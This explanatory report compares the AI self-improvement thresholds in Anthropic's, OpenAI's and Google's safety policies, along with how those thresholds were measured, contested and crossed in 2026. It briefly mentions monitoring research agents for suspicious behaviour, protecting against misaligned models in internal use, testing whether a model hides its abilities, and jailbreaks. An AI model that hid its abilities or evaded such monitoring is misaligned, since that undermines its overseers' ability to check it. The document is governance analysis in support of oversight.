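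| Anthropic | Either AI could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or progress is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI | Carry out a list of security, monitoring and alignment projects, and report on them |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | AI has helped to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Stronger security (level 3), and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
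| Google, automation level 1 | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | The same safety case, and still stronger security (level 4) if the whole industry adopts it |

In Anthropic's example of a doubling in the pace of progress, a company normally triples both its compute and its algorithmic efficiency each year, so its effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that pace, it would make two years of progress in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient that year, instead of the usual three.

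The required responses differ even more than the conditions that trigger them. Only OpenAI's Critical threshold calls for a halt to development. Google requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing a model or putting it to high-risk internal use, but not before developing it further. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement requires only security controls, whereas its High threshold for hacking also requires protection against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use. This leaves a notable gap, because research agents are also a form of large-scale internal use.

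Under its previous, stricter policy, Anthropic would have stopped training at a threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped this pledge partly because an executive saw little sense in binding the company while competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from its much more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. These include protecting models from the most capable states and limiting what even the chief executive can do with the models. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

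Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker. The first condition is unlikely to apply while the leading American companies are only a few months apart. Judging the second requires information that competitors rarely publish.

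### Whether OpenAI's threshold would come too late

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a company following OpenAI's policy would stop much too late, because the red line is crossed only after AI progress has run at five times the old pace for "several months". If that means six months, the company would already have made 30 months of progress at the old pace, which the post rounds up to three years. If it means three months, the figure would be 15 months.

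The six-month calculation is generous to OpenAI because it assumes the pace jumps straight to five times normal. If the pace instead climbed steadily from one to five times normal over the previous year, that year would bring three years of progress. Capabilities would then have advanced by five and a half years' worth in the 18 months before OpenAI had to stop.

OpenAI's framework also has an earlier warning, the "superhuman research-scientist agent". The post objects that such an agent would already be better than the best human researchers, and that the framework contains no test for one. Forecasters who predict a Superhuman AI Researcher have at least had to specify what it could replace and how much compute it could use.

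The High threshold comes earlier still, and OpenAI intends to have made significant progress by then on the safety research and security it will need at Critical. This partly answers the criticism that safeguards would come too late. But "significant progress" is no easier to check than "several months", and the only firm requirement at High is protection against theft.

OpenAI has not defined a generation of models either. Its one example is the step from the reasoning model o1 to its successor o3, which would have to take four weeks instead of, by implication, about 20. The post notes that there is no settled way to decide whether two later models are as far apart as o1 and o3. It also cites Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms double in efficiency every 4.5 to 14.3 months, and suggests that a fivefold acceleration might already be within the error of such measurements.

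That last point seems too strong, because an error that affects the old and new rates equally cancels out when one is divided by the other. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method. That range is wide but well below five, so a true fivefold acceleration would probably be obvious. Anthropic's twofold threshold, which the post presents as the better choice, would be reached much earlier but is harder to measure.

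OpenAI's threshold is later than it looks because it uses 2024 as the starting point. By nostalgebraist's estimate, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled that year, when it introduced reasoning models, so five times the faster pace would be about ten times the earlier one.

The post's other two objections are about who applies the threshold. The first is that OpenAI alone judges whether a model has reached it. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology, hacking and even whether the model was hiding its abilities, but none for self-improvement. The second is that OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. Fortune (2025) reported that this could allow the release of a model with "critical risk", whereas OpenAI had previously ruled out anything above medium. To relax them, OpenAI has to announce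 the change publicly, conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI makes that assessment too, so the conditions restrain it less than they seem to.

OpenAI's handling of the hacking threshold suggests how it would handle the self-improvement one, since the Critical level for hacking also calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI suspected in August 2026 that Astra might reach that level, it moved the work to more secure environments and continued it. In September, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached Critical. By November, GPT-6 Astra was among the best models on the market. A Critical rating for self-improvement might well lead to a few weeks of disruption and much tighter controls instead of a long halt. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*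 had already pointed out that the responses at Critical were not yet specified, and OpenAI itself writes the standard for ending a halt.

### A halt at a two-month time horizon

The LessWrong post proposes a simpler rule, under which a company should halt when its AI reaches a 50% time horizon of two months on METR's measure, and an independent body should decide whether it has. The post's reason for two months is that a good researcher needs about that long, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. By the post's own account, the number is somewhat arbitrary and matters less than having a concrete commitment in advance.

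The post expected this to leave roughly two years to prepare, with horizons doubling every three and a half months, but it may leave less. Two working months are about 334 hours. In November, the best public models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, so three more doublings would reach two working months. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the halt would come around October 2027. At METR's original seven months, it would come in the second half of 2028. A rule would need to specify working hours, because two calendar months are 1,440 hours, another two doublings away.

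This has advantages over OpenAI's threshold. METR publishes its method, people outside the company can apply it, and a breach would be hard to explain away. Measuring the horizon near two months would be difficult, though. The confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a gap of 2.7 doublings. An interval that wide could move the date of the halt by nearly ten months, depending on which end the judge believed. Narrowing it would require paying people to do many tasks that take months. The judge would also need access to models before their release, since a company can use them for research long before then.

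The measure is also a weak guide to the danger. A model with a 50% horizon of two months might have an 80% horizon of only 21 hours, if success falls with task length as gradually as in the earlier examples. METR's tasks also come with clear goals, while someone writing a conference paper has to find a question worth answering. A company could reach the limit with AI that is excellent at long programming jobs but still depends on people to direct its research. Another company might speed up its research dramatically by reorganising it around many less capable agents, and still stay below the limit.

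A two-month time horizon would work better as a reason to call in outside evaluators than as the only reason to halt. It is public and would come fairly early, and a false alarm would lead to a few weeks of inspection. A halt needs stronger evidence and a rule for when work may resume. Neither a time horizon nor OpenAI's current policy provides that rule.

### Anthropic's threshold in 2026

Outsiders have closely examined only one of the three companies' thresholds, Anthropic's. In May, METR reviewed what Anthropic had written about automated research in its February risk report. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone.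 Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July. The July revision excludes cases where AI doubles the speed of research but a chip shortage slows it by just as much, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic's reason was that the pace might then continue instead of accelerating. It said the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

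The reasoning is sound if the main danger is runaway acceleration. But people can also lose track of research that AI does at the old pace, and a shortage of chips wouldn't make that research easier to follow. Monitoring should therefore have its own threshold, based on how much of the research AI does rather than on how much the research speeds up.

The new wording took effect on 8 July, a week before the date that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applies to. When the report came out in August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and was keeping a stronger model, "Model 2", for internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was not slowing development broadly.

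In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it found it "plausible" that the true factor was above two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

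METR was right about that, because if errors in both directions had been equally likely, an estimate of 1.97 would have meant nearly even odds that Anthropic had already doubled its pace. Even allowing for Anthropic's view that the figure was probably too high, the chance was far from negligible, and nothing in the public wording indicated it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

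Anthropic's position then changed quickly. To list on the stock market, it had to describe its risks to investors in a prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of the relevant paragraph.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
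| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to notice an acceleration in time before |
| 5 November | METR's review | Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic appears to have crossed it already |
| 9 November | Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though that is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met it, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expects |

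Cotra based her reading on METR's measurement of past progress and the wording of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic reached the same conclusion four days later on different grounds. Its policy allows it to act on an observed or expected doubling, and it relied on an expected one. It could therefore also write, a day before reaching that conclusion, that its newest released model had not met the threshold.

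Acting on expectation is sensible, because by the time benchmark scores show that the pace of progress has doubled, the company has already done the faster research. If it waits for the scores, the safeguards come late. But outsiders can check a measurement more easily than a forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not disclose which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

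### What crossing the threshold changed

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, at this threshold, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects. The policy describes the roadmap's contents as public goals and "not hard commitments".

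The goals are substantial. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and regular tests of its models' alignment. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one goal on 6 October, almost three months early, by finishing an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The system had to match everyone in Anthropic's public reward programme combined. It helps prevent outsiders from using Claude to make biological weapons, but it does little to show what thousands of research agents are doing inside the company, which is the more urgent problem when AI speeds up research.

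Anthropic must also get an outside review if a risk report covers a model past the threshold and Anthropic has redacted important information. At least one external reviewer must then see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. But the rule depends on the models a report covers, and Anthropic based its November decision on models it expects to build. Read literally, the policy would let Anthropic declare the threshold met and still conclude that no model in the next report requires the review. Anthropic could remove the doubt by commissioning the review anyway.

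The policy did not require the six-week training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. Anthropic did more than its threshold required, which is an encouraging sign of its intentions. But outsiders could not have predicted the delay from the policy, and they can't count on another one.

### What a number settles and what it leaves open

Because Anthropic's threshold is a number, METR could compare 1.97 with two and object to how Anthropic had described it, and Cotra could argue that the company was past its own limit. Nobody can make such arguments about Google's acceleration threshold, because Google has not specified how much faster counts as "substantially". Its engineers have used AI to cut training time by 1%, which is surely too little, but an outsider cannot tell whether 30% would be enough.

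The number still needs a baseline. Anthropic compares its progress both with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest pace it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. This prevents it from declaring an emergency just because it has recovered from a slow year. But METR's 19-month baseline may not be the period that Anthropic's policy calls for, so Cotra's conclusion, though reasonable, does not follow from METR's ratio alone.

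The result could also depend on how much of the speedup must be attributed to AI. Anthropic's policy only requires it to be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and METR's guess of 80% clearly meets that standard. If the policy required AI alone to have doubled the pace, the same evidence would give a factor of about 1.7, and Anthropic would still be below the threshold. The low standard is a good choice because METR found no consensus among Anthropic's researchers about the cause, and a company required to prove the cause could wait for years.

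A further condition, which has received less attention, is that continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. If Anthropic has merely caught up with OpenAI's training methods, it does not meet this condition, even if the figure of two is accurate. By declaring the threshold met, Anthropic has implied that it expects the acceleration to continue. This is informative because the company can see evidence that the public can't.

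Near the threshold, measurement error matters more than any of these definitions. With a baseline of 15 points a year on Anthropic's capabilities index, the difference between an acceleration of 1.97 and one of 2 is less than half a point a year, which no current method can measure. METR's interval for the acceleration in benchmark scores ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so whether Anthropic counted as "below two" in the summer depended more on how it treated uncertainty than on anything it had measured.

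A policy can address this by stating whether a threshold counts as crossed when the evidence is uncertain. OpenAI in practice treated doubt as a reason to act when it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities, instead of waiting until it was sure. By that standard, Anthropic would have acted on its threshold by August at the latest. This approach causes more false alarms, since an interval that includes two might also include 1.5. False alarms are acceptable when the response is to keep better logs, but much harder to accept when the response is a halt. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding responses, and the events of 2026 are a good reason to do so.

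### Who decides

At all three companies, the company's own staff decide whether it has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Google leaves the decision to the "appropriate governance function", and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for still relying on internal judgment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If they justify going ahead largely by what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

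The current responsible scaling officer is Sam McCandlish, a co-founder. Brinsa reports that McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, but defended the redactions as commercially necessary. He may be sincere, but he still has to judge whether his company has reached a limit that could cost it money, using evidence it doesn't want to publish.

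The trust can request an outside review of any risk report. It had not done so for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed the section on automated research as part of its wider investigation, which depended on Anthropic being willing to provide access.

Outside auditors may soon become routine. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

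How much this helps will depend on what the auditors examine. Anthropic already plans to commission a yearly outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, but under its policy this check will not cover "substantive outcomes". An auditor working within the same limits could confirm that the right people signed the August risk report without checking whether it was fair to describe 1.97 as "less than two". To test a threshold, the auditor would have to see the unredacted data, choose the baseline and estimate the acceleration independently, and publish the result even if the company disagreed.

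It is also harder for auditors to stay independent when the company pays them. METR accepted no payment for its work at Anthropic, and Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or whose success depends entirely on working with it and similar companies. An auditing firm that hopes to keep six large clients could easily fail to meet that standard. The companies could reduce the problem by letting a government body choose the auditors or by paying them through a common fund.
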